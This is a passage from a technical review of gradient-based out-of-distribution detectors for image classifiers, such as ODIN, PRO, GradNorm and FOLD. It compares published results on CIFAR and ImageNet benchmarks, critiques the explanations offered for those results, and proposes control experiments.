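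The tuning results in the same paper show that not every OOD set follows the pattern. For this DenseNet, tuning gave T = 1000 for every OOD set and ε = 0.0014 for all of them except cropped LSUN, where it gave ε = 0, meaning no perturbation. Liang and colleagues also tested each pair of settings on the other OOD sets, which shows the effect of the perturbation at a fixed temperature.

| OOD set | FPR95 with ε = 0 | FPR95 with ε = 0.0014 |
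|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet, resized | 14.9% | 7.5% |
| LSUN, cropped | 8.1% | 13.8% |
| LSUN, resized | 10.4% | 4.8% |
| iSUN | 12.6% | 6.3% |

The step made detection worse on cropped LSUN, which suggests that those images have larger gradients than CIFAR-10 images with similar scores. On a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, the search gave ε = 0.0038 for the same cropped images, close to the largest value tested. Whether familiar or unfamiliar inputs have larger gradients can therefore depend on both the OOD set and the training data.

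### PRO: searching for the lowest nearby score

Chen and colleagues built their detector, PRO (Perturbation-Rectified OOD detection), on the opposite observation, that a small change to the pixels can lower confidence more on OOD images. PRO therefore looks for the lowest score near each image. It works with any differentiable score g for which high values indicate ID images, such as MSP:

1. It computes g for the original image and records the result.
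2. It moves every pixel value by ε in the direction that lowers the score: x_{t+1} = x_t − ε · sign(∇g(x_t)).
3. It computes and records the score of the altered image.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has taken K steps, then returns the lowest score on record.

The last step is necessary because the score does not always fall. With a large ε, many OOD scores rose even though the step followed the downward gradient. Suppose an image's successive scores are 0.98, 0.91, 0.87 and 0.93. PRO returns the lowest, 0.87, while a detector using only the final image would return 0.93.

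Chen and colleagues define the ideal score as the lowest one reachable by changing each pixel value by at most ε. Their algorithm, PRO, can exceed that limit because it takes K steps of length ε. Their example settings for MSP on CIFAR-10 are three steps of 0.0003 in normalised pixel values. Together, these steps change a pixel value by at most about 0.0002 on the scale from 0 to 1, roughly a sixth of ODIN's typical step. Chen and colleagues allow up to seven steps, so PRO can need seven backward passes and eight forward passes per image, including the forward pass that labels it.

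Chen and colleagues also argue that training a network to resist adversarial changes should help PRO. Suppose the worst-case training loss within the allowed perturbation averages less than E on ID images. Jensen's inequality then implies that the lowest top probability within that range averages more than exp(−E), which is about 0.905 for E = 0.1. For OOD images, they argue only that training does not encourage the network to keep its confidence stable on images it was not trained on.

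### PRO on standard and robust networks

Chen and colleagues tested PRO on a standard CIFAR-10 network from OpenOOD and on a robust one called LRR, named after its training method, Learning Rate Rewinding. They describe LRR as adversarially trained, but they chose it for its accuracy on images with common corruptions. That accuracy does not guarantee the bounded worst-case loss that their argument requires.

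The table shows FPR95 in per cent, first without PRO and then with it. GEN is a generalised entropy score computed from the class probabilities. The tests follow OpenOOD in treating OOD images as the positive class, so these figures are not comparable with those in the ODIN paper.

| OOD set | Standard, MSP | Standard, GEN | LRR, MSP | LRR, GEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (near) | 53.1 → 38.2 | 58.8 → 37.4 | 44.9 → 30.9 | 60.0 → 29.6 |
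| Tiny ImageNet (near) | 43.3 → 32.2 | 48.6 → 30.4 | 34.6 → 24.6 | 46.2 → 22.0 |
| MNIST (far) | 23.6 → 28.7 | 23.0 → 24.1 | 19.7 → 27.8 | 12.5 → 13.2 |
| SVHN (far) | 25.8 → 22.3 | 28.1 → 19.2 | 38.5 → 22.9 | 63.8 → 13.0 |
| Textures (far) | 35.0 → 32.9 | 40.7 → 34.9 | 22.5 → 27.1 | 27.0 → 20.9 |
| Places365 (far) | 42.5 → 33.9 | 47.0 → 31.7 | 36.9 → 24.9 | 47.6 → 20.4 |
| Average | 37.2 → 31.4 | 41.0 → 29.6 | 32.9 → 26.4 | 42.9 → 19.8 |

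PRO clearly improved detection on both near-OOD sets, where ODIN's upward step had helped little or not at all. It worsened detection on MNIST in all four columns, most with MSP.

With MSP, average AUROC barely improved, rising from 89.8% to 90.1% on the standard network and staying at 91.6% on LRR. The gains in FPR95 were larger, probably because the most confident 5% of OOD images determine its threshold in these tests. A search that lowers those few scores can greatly improve FPR95 while barely changing the overall ranking. GEN's average AUROC improved more, from 90.3% to 91.8% on the standard network and from 92.1% to 95.0% on LRR.

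The benefit shrank on harder classification tasks. On a standard CIFAR-100 network, PRO raised MSP's near-OOD AUROC from 80.3% to 80.8%, but FPR95 worsened from 54.8% to 56.1%. On ImageNet, near-OOD AUROC rose from 76.0% to 76.9%. Chen and colleagues found that the same perturbation changed ID scores more in networks with more classes, so searching for lower scores also lowers the scores of many ID images.

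### Why ODIN's upward step might fail

Chen and colleagues blame ODIN's poor results on OpenOOD partly on the high confidence of ID images, which leaves the upward step little room to raise their scores. This argument concerns the size of the probabilities, but a detector depends on their order. In the earlier two-class example, the gap's gradient has a norm of 900 for the ID image and 400 for the OOD image. A downward step of 0.0014 changes the two images as follows:

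| | ID image | OOD image |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the logits | 8 → 6.74 | 3 → 2.44 |
| Top probability at T = 1 | 0.9997 → 0.9988 | 0.9526 → 0.9198 |

The OOD image's probability falls about 39 times as far as the ID image's, which matches the pattern that Chen and colleagues report. But its logit gap falls less than half as far, because its gap gradient is smaller. The step therefore brings the two images' logit gaps closer together but moves their probabilities further apart. A larger fall in probability on OOD images is compatible with the larger gradients that Liang and colleagues found on ID images at T = 1000.

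Chen and colleagues support their observation with plots of how the score changes around four ID and four OOD images. MSP varied less around the ID images than around the OOD images. They also note that softmax scores generally vary less than energy scores, and suggest that this is because logits are less directly connected to the training loss. A simpler explanation is that the softmax flattens out near a probability of 1, while the energy score has no upper limit.

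High confidence also doesn't prevent ID scores from rising at ODIN's usual temperature of T = 1000, where the top probability in a ten-class network is close to 0.1. For ODIN to fail at this temperature, the mean logit margin must increase more for OOD images than for ID images with similar margins. That may well happen on some networks, but it depends on logit gradients, which the plots of MSP do not measure.

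The upward step does not always fail on near-OOD images. In the 2017 tests, ODIN lowered FPR95 by about ten points with CIFAR-10 as training data and CIFAR-100 as the OOD set. However, the temperature and the step were tuned together on OOD images, so most of the gain may have come from the temperature.

### Larger curvature on unfamiliar images

Park and colleagues estimated the largest eigenvalue of the weight Hessian from products of the Hessian with chosen vectors, which avoids storing the whole matrix. The table adds values for three other training sets to the CIFAR-10 values given earlier. The researchers used a ResNet-50 for the full ImageNet and ResNet-18s for the other datasets.

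| Training data | ID | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 203 | 1,228 | 3,417 |
| CIFAR-100 | 317 | 682 | 2,348 |
| ImageNet-200 | 549 | 942 | 1,148 |
| ImageNet | 702 | 1,171 | 1,972 |

The gap varied greatly between datasets. The far-OOD value was about 17 times the ID value on CIFAR-10, but only about twice on ImageNet-200. The Hessian's trace was also smallest for ID data. On CIFAR-100, however, the trace was only slightly larger for far-OOD data (about 26,000) than for near-OOD data (about 25,400), so curvature does not always grow steadily as images become less familiar.

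These values describe the average loss over whole datasets, but a detector has to classify single images. Park and colleagues also computed the trace for individual images. The traces for ID images clustered near the low end, and those for OOD images were larger and more spread out.

Some of this difference would arise from confidence alone. For the cross-entropy loss L with target probabilities t_j, the Hessian with respect to the weights θ is

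∇²_θ L = Jᵀ (diag(p) − ppᵀ) J + Σ_j (p_j − t_j) ∇²_θ f_j

where J contains the derivatives of the logits f_j with respect to the weights, p is the vector of class probabilities, and diag(p) is the matrix with those probabilities on its diagonal. The matrix in brackets shrinks as the network becomes more certain. Its trace is 1 − Σ_j p_j², which equals 0.18 for two classes with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, but only 0.002 for 0.999 and 0.001. That is a factor of 90, larger than any ratio in the table. The second term depends on the target label, so the curvature on an OOD image can also depend on which label stands in for the missing correct one.

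FOLD scores inputs by the trace of the less compute-intensive feature Hessian. Its AUROC averaged 87.2% over the CIFAR and ImageNet benchmarks, compared with 84.4% for MSP. Much of that gain seems to come from normalising the features. On CIFAR-10, MSP with fully normalised features reached an AUROC of 92.0% and an FPR95 of 27.8%, compared with 92.5% and 29.4% for FOLD. On ImageNet-200, with partial normalisation for both, the AUROCs were 88.3% for MSP and 88.7% for FOLD. Park and colleagues also tried the Hessian with respect to the logits, whose trace depends only on the class probabilities. It did as well as the feature Hessian on CIFAR-10 but had a lower AUROC on ImageNet-200 (86.4% compared with 88.7%). The last layer's weights therefore seem to improve detection on the harder dataset.

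Their theorem about curvature also relies on differences in confidence. It considers two classes whose features follow Gaussian distributions centred at μ and −μ, with a shared covariance matrix Σ. The OOD features have the same covariance but are centred at cRμ and −cRμ, where c rescales the centres and R rotates them. If

c · |μᵀ Σ⁻¹ Rμ| ≤ μᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ

then the expected trace is at least as large for OOD data as for ID data. The condition requires the OOD centres to lie no further from the decision boundary than the ID centres. If the OOD centres lie further away, for example at 2μ and −2μ, the same calculation gives them the smaller expected trace. The theorem thus shows that low confidence produces high curvature, but it assumes that OOD inputs have lower confidence. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis offers intuition instead of a formal guarantee for deep networks.

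### The gradient of an estimated density

Another prediction concerns how quickly an estimate of the data's probability density changes around an image. Grathwohl and colleagues (2020), in *Your Classifier Is Secretly an Energy Based Model and You Should Treat It Like One*, read such an estimate from a classifier's logits:

log p(x) = log Σ_j exp(f_j(x)) − log Z

Z is a constant that makes the density integrate to 1. It is impractical to compute, but it disappears from the gradient of log p(x). The approximate-mass score is −‖∇_x log p(x)‖₂, so a large gradient indicates an OOD image.

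Grathwohl and colleagues start from the difference between density and probability mass. A point can have high density and still be an unlikely sample if the density falls so steeply around it that the surrounding region contains little probability mass. They expect the density to change more gradually around real data.

This heuristic fails in some simple cases. For a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, the norm of the log-density gradient equals the distance from the centre. Typical samples lie about 55 units from the centre, so their gradient norm is about 55. The centre itself has a gradient of zero and receives the best possible score, although almost no samples fall near it.

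At T = 1, the approximate-mass score and ODIN are closely related. The log softmax score equals the top logit minus log Σ_j exp(f_j), so

∇_x log S_ŷ(x) = ∇_x f_ŷ(x) − ∇_x log p(x)

ODIN's gradient is therefore the top logit's gradient minus the density gradient. When the network is nearly certain, these two gradients are almost equal, so ODIN's gradient is close to zero even though the density gradient may be large.

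Ordinary classifier training also leaves the density undetermined. Adding the same function of x to every logit changes the density gradient but not the class probabilities, so the training loss stays the same. Grathwohl and colleagues instead train their network on the density as well as the labels, so measurements of ODIN's gradient on an ordinary classifier are not evidence for or against their prediction.

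### A misreported direction for GradNorm

One apparent conflict arises because *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* misdescribes GradNorm. It defines GradNorm as the L2 norm of the loss gradient with respect to the input, with the predicted class as the label, and states that larger values indicate OOD images. The original GradNorm uses a different norm, takes the gradient with respect to a different variable, and has a different target, and its larger values indicate in-distribution images.

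The formula in that description contains ODIN's gradient at T = 1, because the loss for the predicted class is minus the log softmax score. This quantity is plausibly larger for OOD images, since lower confidence tends to make the gradient larger. But that is not evidence about GradNorm, and a program that used the original GradNorm formula with the reversed direction would accept the images it should reject. The mistake does not affect the paper's main comparison of detectors, which leaves out GradNorm. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, correctly describe GradNorm's gradients as taken with respect to the weights.

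### Which conflicts remain

| Quantity | Setting | Network and training data | Larger for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient of the log softmax score | T = 1000, all images | DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | ID, compared with most OOD sets |
| Input gradient of the log softmax score | T = 1 or 1000, equal scores | DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | ID |
| Change in top probability after a small perturbation | T = 1 | Standard and robust networks, CIFAR-10 | OOD |
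| Curvature of the loss with respect to the weights | Average over each dataset | ResNets, CIFAR and ImageNet | OOD |
| Last-layer weight gradient | Uniform target | ResNet, ImageNet | ID |
| Last-layer weight gradient | Predicted class as target | ResNet, ImageNet | OOD |
| Input gradient of the log density | Prediction | Network also trained on the density | OOD |

The two results for weight gradients are compatible because they use different targets. The curvature result fits with them too. If a label is drawn at random according to the network's predicted probabilities, the average squared norm of the weight gradient is

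Σ_k p_k · ‖∇_θ log p_k‖² = tr(Jᵀ (diag(p) − ppᵀ) J)

This is the trace of the first term in the Hessian formula. When the network is confident, it puts nearly all the probability on the predicted class, so the loss gradient with that class as the target is small. Greater confidence on ID images therefore tends to lower the curvature and this gradient, and to raise the gradient with a uniform target.

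The conflict between ODIN and PRO remains even when their settings are similar. Chen and colleagues also ran PRO on a temperature-scaled softmax score, and their example settings for CIFAR-10 are T = 1000 with five steps of 0.001 in normalised values. Together, the steps move the input by at most about 0.00125 on the scale from 0 to 1, close to ODIN's typical 0.0014. PRO therefore nearly matches ODIN in temperature, score and total distance, but moves the input in the opposite direction.

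On the standard CIFAR-10 network, this version of PRO reached an average FPR95 of 31.9% and an AUROC of 91.5%. Without a step, ranking at T = 1000 is nearly the same as ranking by the top logit. Park and colleagues report an FPR95 of 48.2% and an AUROC of 89.9% for top-logit ranking on the same benchmark, so the downward search seems to help even where the softmax is far from its maximum. If the steps are small enough for the linear approximation to hold, the mean logit margin must have larger gradients on many OOD images than on ID images with similar margins. Liang and colleagues found the opposite on their DenseNet, where ID images had larger gradients.

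Both findings can be correct, because they come from different networks and mostly different OOD sets. Even within one network, the better direction seems to vary. The upward step made detection worse on cropped LSUN in the 2017 tests, and the downward search made it worse on MNIST in the PRO tests. In those MNIST tests, ODIN had the highest AUROC of any detector on the standard network. PRO also takes several steps and keeps the lowest score, so part of its advantage may come from curvature that a single gradient does not capture.

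Training can change weight gradients as well. When Chen and colleagues tested GradNorm on ImageNet networks, its far-OOD AUROC was 90.3% on the standard network but 72.3% on one trained with PixMix, a data augmentation method. MSP's AUROC was nearly the same on both networks, at 85.2% and 85.6%.

A direct test would measure the gradient of the mean logit margin on one network, for ID and OOD images with equal margins, and then take steps of the same length up and down that gradient. Liang and colleagues tried only upward steps, with ε from 0 to 0.004. Chen and colleagues ran both ODIN and PRO on the same networks, but the two detectors differed in the number of steps as well as their direction, and only PRO kept the lowest score.

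## Experiments that remove, replace or train the gradient

A detector may not need a gradient even if the gradients of ID and OOD images clearly differ, because a quantity that takes less computation might separate the images just as well. To find out whether the gradient is needed, researchers have to remove it, replace it or change it through training.

### What temperature and the perturbation each contribute

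ODIN adds temperature scaling and a perturbation to MSP, and only the perturbation uses a gradient. Liang and colleagues tested the two changes separately on networks trained on CIFAR-10, but reported the results only as plots. They also tuned the temperature and perturbation size together on each OOD set and tested those settings on the other sets. The settings tuned on cropped LSUN were T = 1000 and no perturbation, so those tests give numbers for temperature scaling alone.

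The table shows the change in ODIN's FPR95, in percentage points, when T rises from 1 to 1000, and the further change when the perturbation is added. Negative numbers are improvements.

| OOD set | DenseNet, temperature | DenseNet, adding ε = 0.0014 | Wide ResNet, temperature | Wide ResNet, adding ε = 0.0008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet, cropped | −28.1 | −2.3 | −11.8 | −3.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet, resized | −25.8 | −7.4 | −12.7 | −7.1 |
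| LSUN, cropped | −31.2 | +5.7 | −13.2 | +7.1 |
| LSUN, resized | −23.2 | −5.6 | −9.4 | −7.6 |
| iSUN | −24.6 | −6.3 | −11.7 | −7.6 |
| Average | −26.6 | −3.2 | −11.8 | −3.6 |

Most of ODIN's gain on these photographs came from temperature scaling, which uses no gradient. In the headline result, FPR95 fell from 34.7% to 4.3%, and temperature scaling accounts for 28.1 of those 30.4 percentage points.

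The perturbation looks more useful when its gain is measured as a share of the errors left after temperature scaling. For the DenseNet on resized Tiny ImageNet, it halved the remaining FPR95. The gain credited to each change also depends on the order in which they are added, since applying the perturbation first might have shifted some of the credit from temperature to the perturbation. Liang and colleagues' plots for T = 1 show that the perturbation can help on its own, although the two changes together did better overall.

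In a few cases, the search for the best settings chose T = 1, which means no temperature scaling, so any improvement came from the perturbation alone. With the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, this happened for both kinds of synthetic noise, and the perturbation cut FPR95 from about 90% to below 1%. It also happened on all three networks that had to separate CIFAR-20 from CIFAR-80, but the perturbation lowered FPR95 by only two to four percentage points.

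The large effect on noise may come more from changes in the scores of the few low-scoring CIFAR images that set the threshold than from changes in the scores of the noise. At T = 1, images the classifier is uncertain about tend to have the largest gradients, so the step may have raised the scores of these few CIFAR images and moved the threshold above most of the noise.

### The step on other scores and networks

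Later attempts to add ODIN's perturbation to other scores had mixed results. *Out-of-Distribution Detection & Applications With Ablated Learned Temperature Energy* (2024) introduces AbeT, a version of the energy score with a temperature that the network learns. Adding the perturbation made AbeT worse, raising its average FPR95 over four OOD sets by 4.58% to 41.83% and lowering its AUROC by 0.5% to 91.34%. Hsu and colleagues also let the network learn a kind of temperature, but report that their modified perturbation significantly improved detection.

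Chen, Yeh and colleagues ran plain temperature scaling and ODIN on five networks trained on CIFAR-100. Each cell gives the AUROC in per cent, first for temperature scaling and then for ODIN.

| Network | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 77.3 → 83.8 | 79.8 → 74.5 | 79.0 → 78.2 |
| LRR | 78.0 → 95.0 | 79.8 → 66.3 | 79.9 → 76.4 |
| Binary | 69.1 → 91.1 | 82.2 → 64.4 | 77.8 → 73.3 |
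| LRR-CARD-Deck | 70.3 → 80.1 | 84.2 → 84.8 | 79.5 → 77.3 |
| AugMix | 82.8 → 95.7 | 78.8 → 66.7 | 80.8 → 77.3 |

With all five networks, ODIN did better than temperature scaling on MNIST and worse on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, it did much worse with four of the five. MNIST and SVHN both contain digits, so the content of the images does not determine whether ODIN helps.

This comparison does not perfectly isolate the effect of the perturbation, because ODIN may also have used a much higher temperature. Temperature scaling usually uses a moderate temperature, chosen to make the probabilities more realistic. But this difference probably explains little of the larger changes. Ranking by the top logit is close to using T = 1000 without a perturbation, and on the standard network its average far-OOD AUROC was less than one point above that of temperature scaling.

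### Igoe and colleagues' challenge

Igoe and colleagues challenged the use of gradients more broadly in their 2022 preprint. They were responding to what they call the feature-extraction hypothesis, Lee and AlRegib's idea that unfamiliar images produce large gradients because the network lacks features for them.

Igoe and colleagues suspected that this hypothesis and the opposite explanation behind GradNorm were both wrong, and that gradient scores with no such explanation behind them would work too. One of the scores they built is ExGrad:

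ExGrad(x) = Σ_k p_k · ‖∇_θ log p_k‖

For each class k, the detector computes the gradient that would result from training on the image with label k, and takes its norm. It then averages these norms, weighted by the predicted probabilities p_k. GradNorm weights all classes equally and averages the gradients before taking the norm. The order matters because gradients can cancel. For example, gradients of 3 and −3 average to zero, but their norms average to 3.

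Igoe and colleagues took ready-made networks for MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 and used 10,000 test images from each dataset. Each dataset served as the ID data with each of the other two as OOD data, giving six pairings. They computed each of seven gradient scores twice, once with the gradients of all parameters and once with those of the last layer only. The table shows the average AUROC over the six pairings.

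| Score | All parameters | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Squared L2 norm of the average gradient, predicted probabilities as weights | 0.725 | 0.741 |
| Average L1 norm, equal weights | 0.825 | 0.850 |
| Average squared L2 norm, equal weights | 0.867 | 0.887 |
| GradNorm | 0.892 | 0.906 |
| Average squared L2 norm, weights of log p_k | 0.921 | 0.910 |
| Average squared L2 norm, predicted probabilities as weights | 0.921 | 0.919 |
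| ExGrad | 0.926 | 0.925 |
| Σ_k p_k (1 − p_k), no gradient | 0.933 | 0.933 |
| Σ_k \|1/C − p_k\|, no gradient | 0.935 | 0.935 |

The last two scores are the output factors of ExGrad and GradNorm. Both beat every gradient score in the table, including ExGrad and GradNorm themselves. Multiplying these factors by the feature norm, which turns them into gradient norms, made detection worse on average.

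The score in the first row should not work, because the gradient it uses is zero for every image. The gradients of log p_k, weighted by the predicted probabilities, add up to the gradient of Σ_k p_k, and that sum is always one. An AUROC of 0.741 must come from rounding errors or from a program that differs from the printed formula.

The pattern in the averages does not hold for every dataset pair. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and SVHN as the OOD data, GradNorm reached an AUROC of 0.995, compared with 0.948 for its output factor, so the feature norm helped a lot. With SVHN as the ID data and MNIST as the OOD data, ExGrad had the highest AUROC of any score, at 0.840, while GradNorm's output factor reached 0.811.

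Plain MSP averaged 0.932 on the same pairings, almost the same as the two new gradient-free scores. The small tests are therefore better evidence that the 2016 baseline was enough for these pairings than that Igoe and colleagues had found a better detector. Six pairings of three easy datasets also can't establish a ranking among scores that differ by less than one point, when each score varies by several points between pairings.

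### ImageNet and the feature norm

The results were different on ImageNet, where Igoe and colleagues used a 101-layer ResNet and the four OOD sets from the GradNorm tests. They combined four output scores with the feature norm, ‖h‖₁.

| Output score | Average AUROC alone | Average AUROC times the feature norm |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.792 | 0.821 |
| Energy | 0.827 | 0.879 |
| Distance from the uniform distribution | 0.816 | 0.864 (GradNorm) |
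| 1 − Σ_k p_k (1 − p_k) | 0.799 | 0.748 |

No output score on its own matched GradNorm, so the claim that output probabilities are enough does not extend to ImageNet. Energy times the feature norm did better than GradNorm on all four OOD sets, by 0.6 to 2.3 points. Igoe and colleagues conclude that GradNorm works because it combines features and outputs.

This experiment replaces one product of features and outputs with another. GradNorm's last-layer gradient is already such a product, so the comparison could not have revealed any further information in the gradient. It does show that GradNorm's particular product is not special, since a different product, which is not the norm of GradNorm's gradient, separated the images better.

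ExGrad averaged only 0.694 on ImageNet, although it was the best gradient score on the small datasets. Igoe and colleagues could not explain this. Part of the reason may be the conflict between ExGrad's two factors, which does more harm where the feature norm is more informative. That conflict does not explain the last row of the table, where both factors should be larger for ID images but their product still did worse than the output score alone.

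Igoe and colleagues also tried 12 norms of the features with each of the four output scores. The best of the 48 combinations was energy times the norm with an exponent of 0.3, which reached 0.917. A small exponent gives more weight to how many features are active and less to how large they are. MOS, a method that requires special training, reached 0.901 on the same benchmark. Igoe and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is unfair because they searched for the best exponent on the test images. The 0.879 result uses the ordinary L1 norm and does not depend on that search.

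### BatchGrad and the feature-extraction hypothesis

If the feature-extraction hypothesis is right and gradients show which features a network lacks, the layers that extract features should be more informative than the last layer. In the small tests, using all the parameters raised the average AUROC by at most 1.1 points and lowered it for four of the seven scores. GradNorm's layer tests on ImageNet had also given evidence against this prediction.

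Igoe and colleagues thought that these tests might be unfair to the hypothesis. The gradient for a single image belongs to a very easy learning problem, because a network can fit one image by changing its output for that image, whatever happens to all other images. It need not learn any new features. They therefore designed BatchGrad, which adds one training image from each class to the loss:

BatchGrad(x) = Σ_k p_k · ‖∇_θ (log p_k(x) + Σ_i log p_{y_i}(x_i))‖₁

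Here x_i is a training image of class i and y_i is its correct label. To fit both the new image and the training images, a network would have to keep what it had learned. If missing features produce large gradients, the whole network's gradient should now be more informative than the last layer's.

Instead, BatchGrad averaged a higher AUROC on the six small pairings with the last layer's gradients (0.925) than with the whole network's (0.787). The whole-network version also had a larger standard deviation (0.224 compared with 0.044), so it must have failed badly on at least one pairing.

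These results count against the hypothesis as an explanation of the detectors that existed in 2022, but they do not rule out useful information in deeper layers. A gradient's norm measures how steep the loss is at the network's current weights, not how far the weights would have to move, and a steep loss can be quick to reduce. BatchGrad also sums the absolute gradient entries of the entire network, so if OOD images produced larger gradients in one layer and smaller ones in another, the differences could cancel out.

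Lee and AlRegib's own detector avoids this problem by giving a second classifier a separate number for each set of parameters. Igoe and colleagues did not test that detector. They describe its target as a uniform distribution, but Lee and AlRegib use a label that marks every class as correct.

### How far the challenge reaches, and the replies to it

Igoe and colleagues list ODIN among the gradient-based methods, but they tested only weight gradients. The factorisation behind their argument does not apply to ODIN, which uses the gradient of a score with respect to the input pixels. That gradient depends on the weights of every layer and on which units are active, so the final features and probabilities do not determine it. ODIN's own component tests are better evidence on whether it needs its gradient. They show a modest average gain on photographs and worse detection on one dataset.

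Igoe and colleagues accept that gradients may contain useful information, but they claim that simpler calculations could provide everything earlier methods extracted from gradients.

Two later papers mention the challenge without answering it. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) summarises it as claiming that most of the information comes from the representations in a network's layers. That paper uses gradients of generative models, which have no class labels, and notes that its theoretical result does not carry over directly to classifiers. It also describes ODIN as relying on OOD inputs being more sensitive, the reverse of what Liang and colleagues observed. Chen, Li and colleagues list the preprint among methods based on weight gradients, then turn to gradients of feature maps.

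Their detector, GAIA, counts nonzero gradients across many layers, and GradPCA uses the direction of the weight gradient. Both use more than the overall size of the gradient, which is all that ExGrad and BatchGrad measure, so the good results of GAIA and GradPCA are compatible with those of Igoe and colleagues. A proper reply to their argument would compare a gradient score from deeper layers with a score computed from the feature values of the same layers. If the gradient score still did better, the gradient would have added something beyond the features.

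### Training a network to suit ODIN

Another way to test an explanation is to strengthen the supposed cause and see whether the effect grows. Jevnisek and Avidan (2022), in *Learning ODIN*, tried to train networks so that the perturbation would raise the scores of ID images more. They added a term called the Gradient Quotient (GQ) to the usual cross-entropy loss:

L = L_CE + λ · ‖∇_x S_y‖₁ / Σ_{j≠y} ‖∇_x S_j‖₁

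S_y is the probability of the correct class y, and the S_j are the probabilities of the other classes. The numerator measures how quickly the correct class's probability changes with the pixels, and the denominator does the same for the other classes. Training uses only ID images, and the weight λ is 10⁻⁶.

They trained each network for 200 epochs with and without the extra term, then ran ODIN at T = 1000 with a perturbation of ε = 0.001 on CIFAR-10 and ε = 0.006 on CIFAR-100. The results are percentages averaged over ten OOD sets, first without GQ and then with it. "Small ResNet" is a simplified network from earlier work on adversarial attacks.

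| Network and training data | AUROC | FPR95 | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 90.5 → 91.9 | 36.6 → 30.2 | 92.2 → 93.3 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 89.1 → 93.6 | 27.8 → 25.1 | 95.3 → 94.3 |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 89.0 → 89.1 | 35.3 → 27.6 | 95.2 → 95.6 |
| Small ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 83.7 → 83.5 | 55.8 → 60.1 | 70.9 → 71.2 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 86.0 → 86.9 | 63.4 → 60.3 | 78.4 → 77.7 |
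| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | 84.5 → 82.0 | 59.8 → 58.2 | 78.4 → 78.3 |

FPR95 improved in five of the six cases. AUROC improved clearly on two of the CIFAR-10 networks but fell on two of the CIFAR-100 networks. Accuracy rose or fell by at most about one point, so better classification does not explain the gains. The ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 had the largest gain in AUROC and the largest loss of accuracy.

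Jevnisek and Avidan's plots for a CIFAR-10 network show that the extra term spread the gradient norms of ID images towards larger values, while those of nearly all the OOD sets changed little. But the mean logit margin also increased for ID images and not for OOD images. At T = 1000, ODIN ranks images by this margin even without a perturbation, so the training may have improved detection through the margins alone. Running ODIN with ε = 0 on the same networks would have settled this, but the reported comparisons do not include this test.

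The printed loss also seems to work against its stated purpose. Jevnisek and Avidan want the gradient of the correct class to be large compared with the others, but training minimises the loss, and the ratio falls when the correct class's gradient, in the numerator, shrinks. Suppose brightening a pixel changes the probabilities of two wrong classes at rates of −2 and −1. The correct class's probability then rises at a rate of 3, because the probabilities must add up to one, and the ratio is 3/(2 + 1) = 1. If the two rates are −2 and +1 instead, the correct class's rate is 1 and the ratio is 1/3. The printed loss is therefore lower in the second case, where half the probability lost by one wrong class goes to the other wrong class.

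The same constraint keeps the ratio from exceeding 1, so with λ = 10⁻⁶ the extra term adds at most a millionth to the loss. A small term can still affect training if its value changes steeply with the weights. But it is surprising that adding such a term raised one network's AUROC by 4.5 points, while increasing λ a hundred-thousandfold, from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹, changed AUROC by less than half a point. Ordinary variation between training runs could account for some of the differences in the table, and Jevnisek and Avidan do not report repeated runs for it.

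They also took a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it for one epoch with the GQ term alone, using a 30-class subset of ImageNet as the ID data. AUROC against CIFAR-100 rose from 92.15% to 99.63% in their table, or to 98.55% in their text. Classification accuracy also rose, from 69.57% to 80.87%, so the fine-tuning changed more than the network's gradients. A comparison with one epoch of ordinary training on the 30 classes would show how much of the AUROC gain came from the new loss.

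*Gradient-Regularized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) takes the opposite approach, penalising large gradients of the detection score during training so that the score varies more smoothly between similar inputs. The paper reports that adding this penalty to existing training methods improves detection on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and that adding it to energy-based training also raises classification accuracy. The two methods use different scores and training procedures, so their results do not directly contradict each other. But if researchers can report better detection both after training meant to enlarge gradients and after training meant to shrink them, such an improvement is weak evidence for ODIN's explanation.

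### A random direction as a control

A direct test of the perturbation would keep ODIN's network, temperature and step size but change the direction of the step. It could replace the sign of each gradient entry with a random +1 or −1, or shuffle the gradient's signs among the pixels. Shuffling keeps the number of increases and decreases the same but breaks their connection to the image. No published study appears to have run this test.

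For a gradient g, ODIN's step raises the logarithm of the score by about ε · ‖g‖₁. If the signs of the step were random instead, the contributions of the pixels would mostly cancel. The change would average zero, with a typical size of ε · ‖g‖₂, where ‖g‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For a CIFAR image with 3,072 gradient entries of equal size, that is about 55 times smaller than the change from ODIN's step. A random step of ODIN's usual length should therefore give almost the same results as temperature scaling alone.

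If a random step improved detection as much as ODIN's gradient step, the gradient would be unnecessary and small changes to the image would be enough. If it did not, the test would show that the gradient's direction matters for moving the score, but not that ID images' scores rise further than OOD images' because of something the original score lacks. A second control could test this by calculating each image's mean logit margin and gradient norm, then swapping the norms between images with nearly equal margins. Detection should get worse only if an image's own gradient norm helps to tell whether it is ID.

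*Out-of-Distribution Detection in Dermatology using Input Perturbation and Subset Scanning* (2021) keeps the gradient step but deliberately uses the temperature and ε that make softmax detection worst. It then applies subset scanning, which searches a layer for groups of unusual activations. The perturbation still improves detection in the network's earlier layers, so a perturbation's effect on the softmax score is a poor guide to its effect on other scores.

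Chen, Yeh and colleagues came closest to testing random directions. They plotted how MSP changes around eight images along two random directions in image space, and remarked that the score would change much more sharply along the gradient. MSP varied less around the ID images even in these random directions. A detector could measure that variation without a backward pass by adding random noise to an image several times and comparing the scores. They did not test such a detector, and eight images are too few to predict how well it would work.

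## How the detectors compare on shared benchmarks

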